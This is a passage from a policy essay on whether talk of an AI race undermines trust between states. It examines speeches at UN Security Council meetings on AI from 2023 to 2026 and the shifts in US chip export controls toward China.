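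Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, replied sharply, saying he had found the American concept note "quite entertaining". He named the United States repeatedly and argued that it had a habit of making rules and then dropping them. For example, he said that it had helped create the world trading system but was now blocking the World Trade Organization and using sanctions against competitors, and that it had warned about climate change while extracting more oil and gas.

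Nebenzia pointed out that the American resolution on AI called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Eight days before the meeting, the United States had put four more Russian technology companies on a blacklist. One was NtechLab, a facial-recognition company whose developers had once beaten a Google team in a competition at the University of Washington. Nebenzia did not mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which was the reason for many Western sanctions. He also did not mention that governments can use facial recognition for the kind of surveillance Blinken had complained about.

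Despite these omissions, Nebenzia's argument is recognisably about trust. He inferred how the United States would treat an AI agreement from how it had treated earlier ones. In Kydd's terms, he was claiming that the United States had already shown through its conduct what kind of state it was, so a conciliatory speech would change nothing. If Russian leaders think this way, American talk of an AI race probably does little further harm to their trust. But Nebenzia had reason to make this argument even if they don't, because it appeals to governments with their own complaints about American sanctions.

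The UN's summary, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, softened this speech as well. It reports that Nebenzia called American ambitions to consider humanity's fate "understandable". In the full record, he says only that Russia understands what the United States "is guided by", which in context is closer to an insult.

Nebenzia also repeated that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI, because the subject concerned every country and the Council has only fifteen members. Russia's veto does not allow it to stop a discussion, and Western presidents of the Council had chosen both of these. For military AI, he preferred a group of experts on autonomous weapons, though he admitted that it had not yet agreed even on terminology. He considered it too early to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI. A government that wanted no such rules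 would also have reason to prefer that group.

Russia offered other countries technical help and an AI network run through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Nebenzia presented this as a way to avoid "new forms of colonialism".

Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as China's ambassador, repeated much of the 2023 complaint. "AI technology is not a cake to be divided among a small group," Fu said, adding that a handful of countries should not decide how the world governs it. Fu opposed "small cliques that target certain countries" and "small enclaves with high walls". The last phrase is probably a reply to Biden's officials, who described their technology controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence". They meant to reassure, since a small yard implies that most trade can continue, but Fu used nearly the same image as an accusation.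 Careful wording apparently did not make the controls acceptable to Beijing, which is evidence against the hope that gentler language alone would restore trust.

Ambassadors Zhang, in 2023, and Fu, in 2024, complained about clubs, barriers and blocked technology, not about American officials calling AI a race. This is fairly weak evidence that governments judge each other mainly by their actions. Many developing countries worry about access to technology, so a speech about trade barriers wins more of their sympathy than one about American rhetoric. The accusation of seeking "technological hegemony" is also a claim about American aims, and Chinese officials could have formed that view partly from American speeches.

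Fu came close to describing the security dilemma when discussing military AI, saying that major powers should respect "the security concerns of other countries" to avoid miscalculations and prevent an arms race. But Fu described China's own record only as responsible, which does little to show that Beijing had avoided the mistake Jervis saw in British ministers before the First World War.

In December 2024, the United States and China named each other only when describing cooperation. Blinken credited China with its General Assembly resolution, and both speakers cited the previous month's meeting in Lima, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Fu added that the two presidents had recalled their countries' dialogue on AI and called for caution in developing military AI. Blinken blamed "repressive regimes", and Fu blamed countries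 he did not name.

Leaving the accused country unnamed may be no more than diplomatic habit, but Nebenzia did not share it, and Russia had no comparable AI agreement with Washington to protect. Delegates still understand an accusation that names no country, and the two governments can more easily put it aside when they next want to negotiate. The Lima statement did not require either side to give anything up or allow an inspection, but both governments chose to advertise it in front of countries whose support they were competing for.

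### Elected members and outside experts

Countries that were not leading in AI spoke more openly about the rivalry. In 2023 Ghana's delegate called on governments to "constrain the excesses of individual national ambitions for combative dominance", according to the United Nations summary. The delegate did not name a country, and the phrase could apply to any of the three powers.

Mozambique's foreign minister, Verónica Macamo Dlhovo, made the clearest statement about trust between states in 2024, calling for international norms that "promote trust and cooperation among States". Most delegates who mentioned trust that day were talking about trustworthy AI. In Dlhovo's account, governments agree on rules first and come to trust each other as a result. Xiao Qian attributes this order to Western thinking, but Dlhovo evidently found it natural too.

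South Korea's delegate, Hwang, was one of the few to name a country as a threat, saying that North Korea was stealing cryptocurrency to pay for weapons of mass destruction and that AI could make such actors more dangerous. Naming North Korea carried little risk, because it was not on the Council and no deal with it was in prospect. Hwang also described AI as a technology that multiplies "all elements of national power", a common premise of competitive framing. But Hwang concluded that AI might escape human control altogether and that the best hope was "borderless cooperation", which shows that a belief in AI's importance can lead to cooperation as well as competition.

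The outside experts paid more attention to companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the 2023 meeting that governments should not leave AI to "a small number of firms competing with one another in the marketplace". Like Ó hÉigeartaigh later, he described the contest as one between companies, though he was speaking for one of them. Clark wanted governments to develop ways to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and noted that American, Chinese and European policies all relied on testing in some form. If so, the rivals could already work together on testing without agreeing about each other's motives.

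Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, suggested using AI to detect "misunderstandings among different countries" but opposed letting it conduct negotiations, because it might reproduce human weaknesses and turn them into much larger risks. Zeng also proposed a Council working group on AI for peace and security.

In 2024, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University proposed an international research institute where countries would pool resources and set global norms "rooted in democratic values". Beijing could easily see an institute with that condition as another exclusive club. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted many countries to train a free and open model together, which would reduce any one country's advantage. But he also saw no evidence that existing systems posed an existential risk, and a government that agreed with him would see less need for the joint caution that makes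 trust valuable in the formal models.

In 2023 Secretary-General Guterres tried to repurpose the race frame by calling for "a race to develop AI for good", to end poverty and cure cancer. Every country would gain from such a race, whoever finished first. Seventeen months later he warned that "the AI arms race" created conditions for misunderstanding and miscalculation.

Ecuador's foreign minister, Gabriela Sommerfeld, used the word "race" in three ways in one 2024 speech. She described a "current race for leadership" in AI, warned that new rules must not set off "a new technological arms race", and borrowed Guterres's phrase to call for a race for the common good. In a count of race language, Sommerfeld would have ranked among the heaviest users that day and Blinken would have scored zero, although China and Russia were complaining about Blinken's government.

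## What delegates told the Security Council in 2025 and 2026

The Council next met formally on AI on 24 September 2025, eight months into Trump's second term and two months after the White House published *Winning the Race*. Talk of an AI race had become much more prominent in the United States since Blinken's mild speech. If such talk damages trust between states, the Chinese and Russian delegates' remarks might show it.

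South Korea held the Council presidency and made a debate on AI its signature event, as Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) had said it would. President Lee Jae-myung chaired the debate and compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow into a predator or a companion. He said the only wise choice was to "compete for national interest while cooperating for the benefit of humankind". More than thirty speakers from outside the Council took part, and the debate ran into a second day.

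### What the powers said in 2025

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected the idea that international bodies should control AI, though sources differ slightly on his wording. Axios (2025) quotes him as rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI". The speech-recognition transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) has "centralized control in global governance", as does the UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The UN wording might leave room for looser kinds of global governance, but a year later he warned against any drift towards it, which suggests that he meant to reject it along with centralized control.

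Kratsios argued that heavy regulation concentrates power, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also listed social equity, climate catastrophism and "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress. He offered other countries an American export programme that would sell them complete packages of AI technology, which allies and trade partners could use to build their own AI systems. He wanted American AI to become "a global gold standard", which is close to David Sacks's definition of winning the race.

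But Kratsios did not mention a race, winning, or China. He called the plan "America's AI Action Plan", though the other delegates could read its full title, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. His only accusation was that improper uses of AI can strengthen "systems of political control and social engineering", and he did not say whose. Someone who studied only Council speeches would conclude that American officials used no more race language under Trump than under Biden.

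China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke just before Kratsios, so he was not replying to him. Ma called for an end to decoupling, severed supply chains and "artificially imposed technological barriers", and criticised governments that define national security too broadly. He also objected to "erecting high fences around a small yard", a phrase used by Biden's officials, who had left office eight months earlier. He did not mention the new American plan or its aim of global dominance. If anything, Ma was milder than Zhang, who in 2023 had accused a developed country of seeking "technological hegemony".

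American language had become much more competitive, but China's complaint in the Council was still about barriers. This is weak evidence against the critics, because a Chinese diplomat had good reason to sound calm while the American delegate was rejecting what most delegates wanted. Beijing could have become more suspicious in private and still had Ma give a conciliatory speech.

Among the great powers, only Russia's representative attacked the race itself. He described it as a drive to outpace geopolitical rivals with a technology that nobody fully understands or controls, without matching efforts to make it safe. He said such a race could, "like the arms race, pose an existential risk to humanity's future". Kratsios had dismissed existential risk two speeches earlier.

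The Russian argument was about accidents, though, not about whether race language makes rivals distrust each other. Most of the speech was about Western power. Russia's representative said Western states have too many seats on the Council and might use it to protect their technological lead. He criticised the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris for leaving out most developing countries, although China took part at Bletchley. He also objected to rules on "responsible" military AI because the same small group of countries would decide what counts as responsible.

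Like Nebenzia in 2024, he wanted to leave military AI to specialist UN bodies and admitted that those bodies had not yet agreed on basic terms. If Russian leaders believed that a race could end humanity, they would presumably want a faster forum. The warning may be sincere, but it also let Russia criticise the leading AI powers without accepting any limits itself.

Britain and France blamed no one. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, told the Council that superintelligence was on the horizon and warned of miscalculation and unintended escalation. He called for "resilience", by which he meant learning to use the tools and building them safely into society, and offered British research on AI safety. France's representative worried that separate sets of rules would lead to "competition between rival models", and wanted a common system based on international law. France accepted a role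 for the Council as long as it fitted in with other UN work.

In these speeches, the powers disagreed about the danger of racing as well as about each other. In the trust dilemma, states cooperate because they think racing could end badly for everyone. Lammy's speech is compatible with that belief, and the Russian delegate stated it outright, but Kratsios treated it as an obstacle to progress. A government that shared his view would have little reason to slow down, even if it fully trusted its rival.

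### China's proposals

Ma's speech also listed Chinese plans for governing AI. China had published a position paper on military AI in 2021. Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping developing countries build and use AI. In 2025 China added its Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Xi had also just launched a broader Global Governance Initiative, which Ma presented as guidance for AI. Ma promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy.

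Ma wanted the UN to play "a central role". He also called the Security Council's part "indispensable", which put him at odds with Russia. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework.

The proposals are weak evidence of China's intentions. A security-seeking government would offer training to poorer countries, but so would one that wanted dominance, since training wins customers and votes. Ma did not offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres or to limit China's own most advanced systems, which would be costly signals in Kydd's sense. The American export programme has the same weakness, because a country that wanted to dominate the world's AI would also be eager to sell it.

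Some Americans see the proposals themselves as competitive moves. The title of Wong and Fedasiuk's (2026) article, *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, presents Chinese diplomacy as an attack. They wrote it after a Chinese vice minister promoted Beijing's ideas at a UN meeting in May 2026. They may be right that China hopes to gain from the rules it proposes, as the United States did when Blinken wanted the Council to enforce norms that American firms had helped to write. But if officials treat the rules as another contest to win, they will take an offer to cooperate for an attempt to get ahead, as Xiao's account of zero-sum thinking in Washington predicts.

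### States outside the contest

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who briefed the 2025 meeting, spoke about trust more directly than any of the great powers' delegates. He said that governments need technology to verify agreements, as they did for nuclear weapons, "because countries may not trust each other". Researchers are working on software and hardware methods for this. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, returned to his remark at the end of her speech, saying that a lack of trust was becoming so great an obstacle that "we will all lose". This was one of the few times a speaker clearly reacted to something said in the room.

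Other delegates mostly traced mistrust to weapons. Guatemala's foreign minister said that AI's military uses worsen "mistrust between states" and leave fewer chances to calm a conflict. Portugal's president gave a similar warning about military misuse. Ecuador's Gabriela Sommerfeld came closest to the critics' argument when she said that the most advanced AI could intensify geopolitical competition and lead to an arms race, but her claim was still about the technology. No one in these speeches said that a government had lost trust in Washington because of how American officials talk.

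In 2025, small states complained much more about being left out of AI than about having to choose between Washington and Beijing. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that the continent refused to become a "lab rat" for other countries' technology. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted global rules to restrain the few countries and companies that hold so much power over everyone else.

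Delegates made similar points on the second day, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The foreign minister of the Maldives, Abdulla Khalil, said that shared computing power and open data could free small islands from "the trap of smallness", but that rules made without them would not fit their lives. Indonesia's foreign minister wanted rules that reflect all voices, not only those of countries with advanced AI. He warned that ignoring divides would "sharpen geopolitical tensions".

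The American–Chinese rivalry has some advantages for countries with these worries. Both powers were offering technology or training, partly to win them over, and a government that can take offers from both may get better terms. But it also risks becoming dependent on one supplier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that AI must not become a tool of "technological monopoly" and that attempts to monopolise strategic advantage would fail, but he also praised China's resolution on sharing AI.

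A few delegates did describe the world as splitting in two. The foreign minister of Belarus, a close ally of Russia, accused the West of building a "silicon curtain" to cut other countries off from AI and gain a military advantage. President Lee had used the same image the day before to raise a similar concern about the gap between those who have the technology and those who don't, but he didn't blame anyone for it.

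### European race language and old quarrels

European delegates used more competitive language in that debate than the American delegate did. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, told the Council that "malign actors are racing ahead" in AI and that countries like his must therefore invest in its defensive uses. He added that this was "not a call for a new arms race". Bulgaria's foreign minister said it was critical to preserve "the technological edge" over those who use AI for harm.

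Mitsotakis's speech illustrates the security dilemma that Jervis described. Mitsotakis knows that Greek military AI is for defence, but a rival has only his word for it, and the rival's own officials are probably saying the same thing. Greece's fears may still be well founded, since Russia had already invaded a European country.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that what matters about AI is "the intent of those who use it", not capabilities. He feared that Russia would share with North Korea or Iran what it had learned from using AI in the war, and thought this was probably already happening. Ukraine's view of Russia's intentions did not depend on Russian speeches about AI.

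India and Pakistan also distrust each other for reasons unrelated to talk of an AI race. Asif said that in their recent conflict one nuclear power had for the first time used autonomous munitions against another, and that military AI "erodes trust". The next day India's representative replied that a neighbour had sponsored cross-border terrorism "for decades". Neither government presents itself as racing the other to superintelligence, but both expect bad faith because of their long history of fighting.

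Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that an incident involving AI could easily cause a misunderstanding between states and then a conflict. He suggested that the Council help governments build confidence in each other through regular exchanges, and possibly coordinate the response to such an incident. The channel that the United States and China agreed on a year later would serve part of that purpose, but it would connect only those two governments and would not involve the Council.

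### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The day after the 2025 debate opened, the UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others. According to CSIS, the Dialogue covers safe development, the lack of AI capacity in developing countries, how different countries' rules fit together, and social and economic effects. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces the UN's role to an advisory body that Guterres convened in 2023. In 2024 all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to more cooperation on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Dialogue and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

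The panel has 40 members. According to New India Abroad, it is meant to assess the evidence on AI for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* reports that Guterres said the panel would let every country take part "on an equal footing" whatever its technological capacity. According to UN Transcripts, co-chairs Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa presented a preliminary report shortly before the first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026.

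In the formal models by Roussel and colleagues, cooperation depends on how harmful leaders think a loss of control would be. If Washington and Beijing have very different estimates of that harm, each will have trouble predicting what the other will do. A panel that both governments respected could give them a shared body of evidence and bring their estimates closer together, even if neither came to trust the other's motives.

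China and Russia welcomed the new bodies in the Council, but the United States did not. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios complained that forums such as the Global Dialogue "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", New India Abroad reports. He opened his speech by recalling how Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to shift the conversation from safety to opportunity, according to the official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). Brookings (2026) saw a widening divide between the United States and China in the summits of summer 2026.

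The panel assesses evidence and the meeting is for discussion, so neither can make anyone do anything. Kratsios still objected strongly because he was worried about what such bodies might become, as his word "drift" shows. Guterres has given him some grounds for this worry, because he hopes that the two bodies will lead to common standards for the most advanced AI, with independent oversight. If they did, the White House would see it as confirmation that the discussion had been heading towards regulation all along.

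Some Council members wanted the Council to do more. At the end of 2025, four of them issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security. In *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Pytlak says the timing was no accident and argues that the Council now has to work out how to respond effectively to such technologies. The statement commits only the four governments that signed it. A substantive Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so they could not adopt one on their own.

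### The frontier AI meeting of September 2026

France brought AI back to the Council on 23 September 2026, at a high-level meeting on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". Bengio spoke again, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The mood had changed since 2025, and Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control.

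Trump had set out the American position in the General Assembly the day before. He said the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, though he promised to watch the technology closely and keep the American lead safely and responsibly. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) notes that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

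Kratsios added in the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to a Chinese-language report for Xinhua by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, which also covers the other major powers. He again directed most of his criticism at the idea of global governance and the people who favour it.

Ambassador Fu Cong called for solidarity and cooperation, and for giving development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasts the United States' rejection of international controls with China's call for shared global governance. Xinhua's account contains no Chinese accusation against anyone, but Fu may still have made one, since Xinhua belongs to the Chinese state and gave his speech a single sentence. In 2023, even the UN's own summary left out Zhang's complaint about hegemony.

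Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that reducing the risks of AI means first of all keeping it under human control. He said each state should decide on those controls for itself, and that any international dialogue should be inclusive, proceed by consensus and take place between governments. Under those rules, a single government could block a decision, and companies like those that had just briefed the Council would have no formal say.

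Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting and argued that AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's capacity to understand, assess and control the risks. He wanted states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. British foreign secretary Miliband said that the world would get the great benefits of AI only once regulation was in place, and called for more transparency from AI companies. Lammy had spoken of resilience a year earlier, and Britain had since moved closer to France and further from the United States.

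France used race language while supporting global rules. In the General Assembly on 22 September, President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged that a global race to build the most advanced models was already under way and said that France intended to take part. He also wanted every region to be able to examine the systems it uses. His foreign minister called for worldwide rules the next day. France's example suggests that competitive framing does not by itself turn governments against cooperation.

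### What the experts asked rivals to do

The experts asked for measures that governments could take without first improving relations with each other. Bengio told the 2026 meeting that no country could contain AI's dangers alone. He wanted states to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to report incidents through a shared system, according to Xinhua. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licences for the most advanced AI.

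Altman proposed common standards for measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. He also wanted fast incident reports, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of vital services such as power grids to warn each other of new weaknesses. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He combined this with his proposal for verification.

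Two days later Washington and Beijing announced their own incident channel. Talks on it had begun before the Council met, so the meeting can't have caused it. But the agreement left much of what the experts had proposed unsettled, including the common definition of an incident that Bengio had asked for.

These companies' requests are also some evidence against the claim that firms persuaded Washington it was in an AI race. OpenAI's 2025 advice to the White House referred to China repeatedly. In 2026 its chief executive, Altman, asked the Security Council for international standards, while the American government resisted them. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call to slow development until safety work could catch up, but had not helped to work out the details. A company can gain from a general promise of caution while its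 rivals wait for someone else to slow down first. Still, if firms were the main source of race language, the government would probably have softened its position when they did.

### November 2026 and the missing decision

The Council discussed AI again on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres asked governments to use the Dialogue and the panel to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks. He also wanted an international framework for managing those risks, under independent oversight. He said AI makers should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines, products he thought the public had come to trust because governments held their makers to account.

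Guterres said that "parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace." If a fake video shows one side breaking a ceasefire, the other may retaliate even if both want the ceasefire to hold, because neither can fully believe the evidence it has about the other. This problem has little to do with race language, and gentler speeches would not make the video less convincing. Better verification would help, and so would a direct line on which one government could ask another whether a report was true.

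In September 2025 he asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but in November 2026 he was still calling on states to start negotiating one. Russia has long preferred to leave the subject to a group of experts, and France wanted that group's work to continue after 2026.

None of the accounts of these meetings records a Council decision on AI, though the subject did come up in negotiations over other texts. In September 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members were preparing their first statement on terrorism in five years. The talks had reportedly been tense, both over references to particular groups and over new language on technology. Such a statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members. A statement on AI itself would be even harder to agree on if language about technology can hold up a text against terrorism, which every member opposes.

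### What changed after 2023

The Council has held four formal meetings on AI. The positions the three rival powers took at them are fairly easy to compare.

| Meeting and host | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Britain | Invites all states to join its declaration on military AI | Wants the UN to coordinate rules; condemns "technological hegemony" | Doubts that the Council should discuss AI |
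| December 2024, United States | Wants the Council to help set and enforce norms | Wants the UN as "main channel"; condemns "small cliques" | Prefers other UN bodies; says Washington ignores its own rules |
| September 2025, South Korea | Rejects control by international bodies; offers exports | Wants the UN in a central role; condemns technological barriers | Prefers other UN bodies; warns about an AI race |
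| September 2026, France | Rejects a pause and global governance | Calls for solidarity and shared governance | Wants national controls and talks by consensus |

The United States changed its position far more than the others did. Blinken called for the Council to enforce norms, and nine months later Kratsios rejected all such efforts. China complained about barriers and praised the UN in nearly every speech, and Russia kept looking for a forum where Western states would have less influence.

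The United States has changed its methods more than its aims. Nextgov reports that the Trump administration also wants to shape global norms for AI, but by keeping the country's technological superiority. Blinken had also based his claim to leadership on America's technology firms. Under Biden, the United States tried to spread its standards through declarations and UN resolutions, while under Trump it hopes other countries will adopt them by buying American systems. Chinese officials may see less difference between the two approaches than American officials do.

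The United States turned against UN governance when its own government changed, and no new Chinese accusation or proposal in the Council explains the shift. Trump's officials also opposed heavy regulation at home. This suggests a dispute about regulation at least as much as a collapse of trust in China.

### Distrust or a dispute about who makes the rules

There are two main explanations for why the Council has often discussed AI but decided little. The first is that the rivals would like common rules but distrust each other too much to agree on them, partly because of talk of an AI race. The second is that they disagree about who should make the rules, or, in the case of the United States, want no global rules at all.

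The first explanation has some support. The White House has complained about Chinese influence over international bodies, and Wong and Fedasiuk's article shows that some American analysts see Chinese proposals as a threat. Chinese speakers have suspected since at least 2022 that American rules and restrictions serve to hold China back. Bengio assumed that distrust is an obstacle when he called for verification, and Pirc Musar plainly agreed with him.

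In 2026 the United States rejected a system of global rules that Britain and France were asking for, and in the same week agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China, the country it had most reason to distrust. This is nearly the reverse of what the distrust explanation predicts, which is that a government will cooperate more readily with its friends than with its rivals. The United States evidently cared more about the kind of arrangement than about the partner. A channel between two governments leaves each free to regulate AI as it likes, while a global body might eventually impose rules on both.

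This argument overlooks that American officials could oppose a UN body because it would include China, and still be happy to work with France and other European countries elsewhere. Helberg did say that the United States was talking to allies about particular threats. But the reasons Kratsios gave in 2025, such as bureaucracy, sovereignty and the cost of regulation, would apply almost as well to a body without China.

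Russia's position also fits the second explanation. Repkin wanted each state to set its own controls, which is closer to the American view than to the French one. Russia and the United States, which deeply distrust each other, both defended national control of AI, while two close American allies argued for stronger international rules. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar division, in which governments and companies disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. According to the Stimson Center, most of the UN's many forums on AI had appeared within about two years. A government that dislikes one forum's likely conclusions can therefore argue that the subject belongs in another.

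Race language could still contribute to the deadlock without reducing trust. A president who believes the country must stay ahead will see every rule as a delay, whether it comes from China, the EU or Congress. Trump's promise to encourage AI and "not rein it in" is consistent with this belief. In that case, critics would be right that competitive framing obstructs cooperation but wrong that it does so by reducing trust, and reassurance from China would change little. It's hard to know how much of the American position comes from this belief, because the administration also dislikes regulation and international bodies, which would lead it to the same position.

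The two explanations also call for different remedies. If distrust is the obstacle, inspections and better monitoring of data centres could make an agreement possible. These measures would not persuade a government that objects to the agreement itself, and might make matters worse, since international inspection is something it fears. Such a government is more likely to accept a narrow bargain that restricts few of its choices.

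Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would therefore test the critics' claim better than the argument over global governance does, because Washington does not want global governance anyway. The ban would take away little that either power could openly defend wanting. If both governments favoured it and it failed because each expected the other to cheat, distrust would be the more likely cause. The next question would be how much of that distrust came from speeches about winning.

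## What governments did: chip controls, looser rules and research ties

Chinese diplomats at the Security Council complained mostly about American barriers to technology. The best documented of these are the export controls on advanced AI chips, which have official texts, dates and stated reasons. Washington has also changed the direction of the controls several times since 2022, so it is possible to check whether they followed the race language and whether Beijing objected to the controls or the language.

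### The largest possible lead

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. For advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Three weeks later the Commerce Department announced its first broad controls on selling such chips to China.

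The controls covered chips and the means of making them. Under a "presumption of denial", officials would normally refuse a licence to sell equipment to Chinese-owned factories that made the more advanced chips. American citizens also needed a licence to help these factories.

The official reasons were mostly military. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said China used these chips for weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. The announcement does not mention a race, but it quotes an official who cited China's goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Six days later, at a public briefing, the bureau linked the controls to Sullivan's phrase about the lead, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government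 Expands Export Controls* (2022). Official sources rarely connect competitive language to a policy so directly.

In his speech, Sullivan was probably explaining controls that the government had already chosen. Restrictions on selling Nvidia's and AMD's best AI chips to China had become public on 1 September, two weeks before he spoke, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The bureau also traces the October rules to a review that a senior official had announced in July.

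The explanation may still have made the policy look worse from Beijing. A government that wants to stay two generations ahead can in principle accept some Chinese progress, but one that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to object to any. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* quotes Sullivan's speech and concludes that the new measures aimed to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" China's ability to develop the technology. Analysts in Beijing could easily draw the same conclusion. Sullivan had also said that the sanctions on Russia showed how export controls could "impose costs on adversaries".

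The break with the past was only partial. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) notes that earlier policy had also blocked some sales of civilian technology if they would weaken an American advantage with possible military uses. Chinese officials therefore had grounds for suspicion before Sullivan's remarks.

A rival can also learn more from controls than from a speech, because controls cost American companies sales. But a security-seeking government would accept those losses to keep chips out of a rival's weapons, and so would a dominance-seeking government that wanted to hold back the rival's economy. Beijing could try to work out which kind it faced from how broad the controls were and how Washington explained them. Sullivan's phrase supported the more hostile interpretation, while the bureau's list of military uses supported the milder one.

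### Tighter, looser and tighter again

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long-term tightening of chip controls since 2022, "in fits and starts". The main changes of direction came after January 2025.

| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tighter |
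| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump's officials say they will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and licences for five more countries | Tighter |

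Trump's officials dropped the Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The rule would have required licences worldwide, so it would have restricted countries that the United States was not trying to beat. Those countries' objections suggest that a restriction can damage relations even without hostile language towards the country concerned.

Competitive language does not reliably lead to restrictions. *Winning the Race* came out in July 2025, and on 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would receive a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' analyses.

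The rule that carried this out in January kept strict conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limited China to half as many units of a chip as customers in the United States had received. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. The stated reason was "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", which is close to Sullivan's reason for restricting sales in 2022. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a senior official added that selling the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

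Nvidia and Anthropic used the idea of an AI race to argue for opposite policies on chip sales, and successive American governments have since used it to justify both. The race became the official reason for the controls, but that reason did not determine how strict they should be.

It is unclear whether the looser rule reassured Beijing. On the day the bureau announced it, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted David Sacks's view that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy. Chinese officials may have feared depending on a supplier that could cut them off again, or wanted to protect their own chipmakers. The rule was a poor signal of good intentions anyway, since a government seeking dominance would also have been happy to sell the chips for a fee, under a cap designed to keep China behind.

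### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced American chip may still be able to rent one over the internet from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The rule of November 2026 was meant to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to sell chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on the bureau's measure of processing performance. An H200 counts for less than 21,000 points, so reaching the threshold would take more than 570 of them. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

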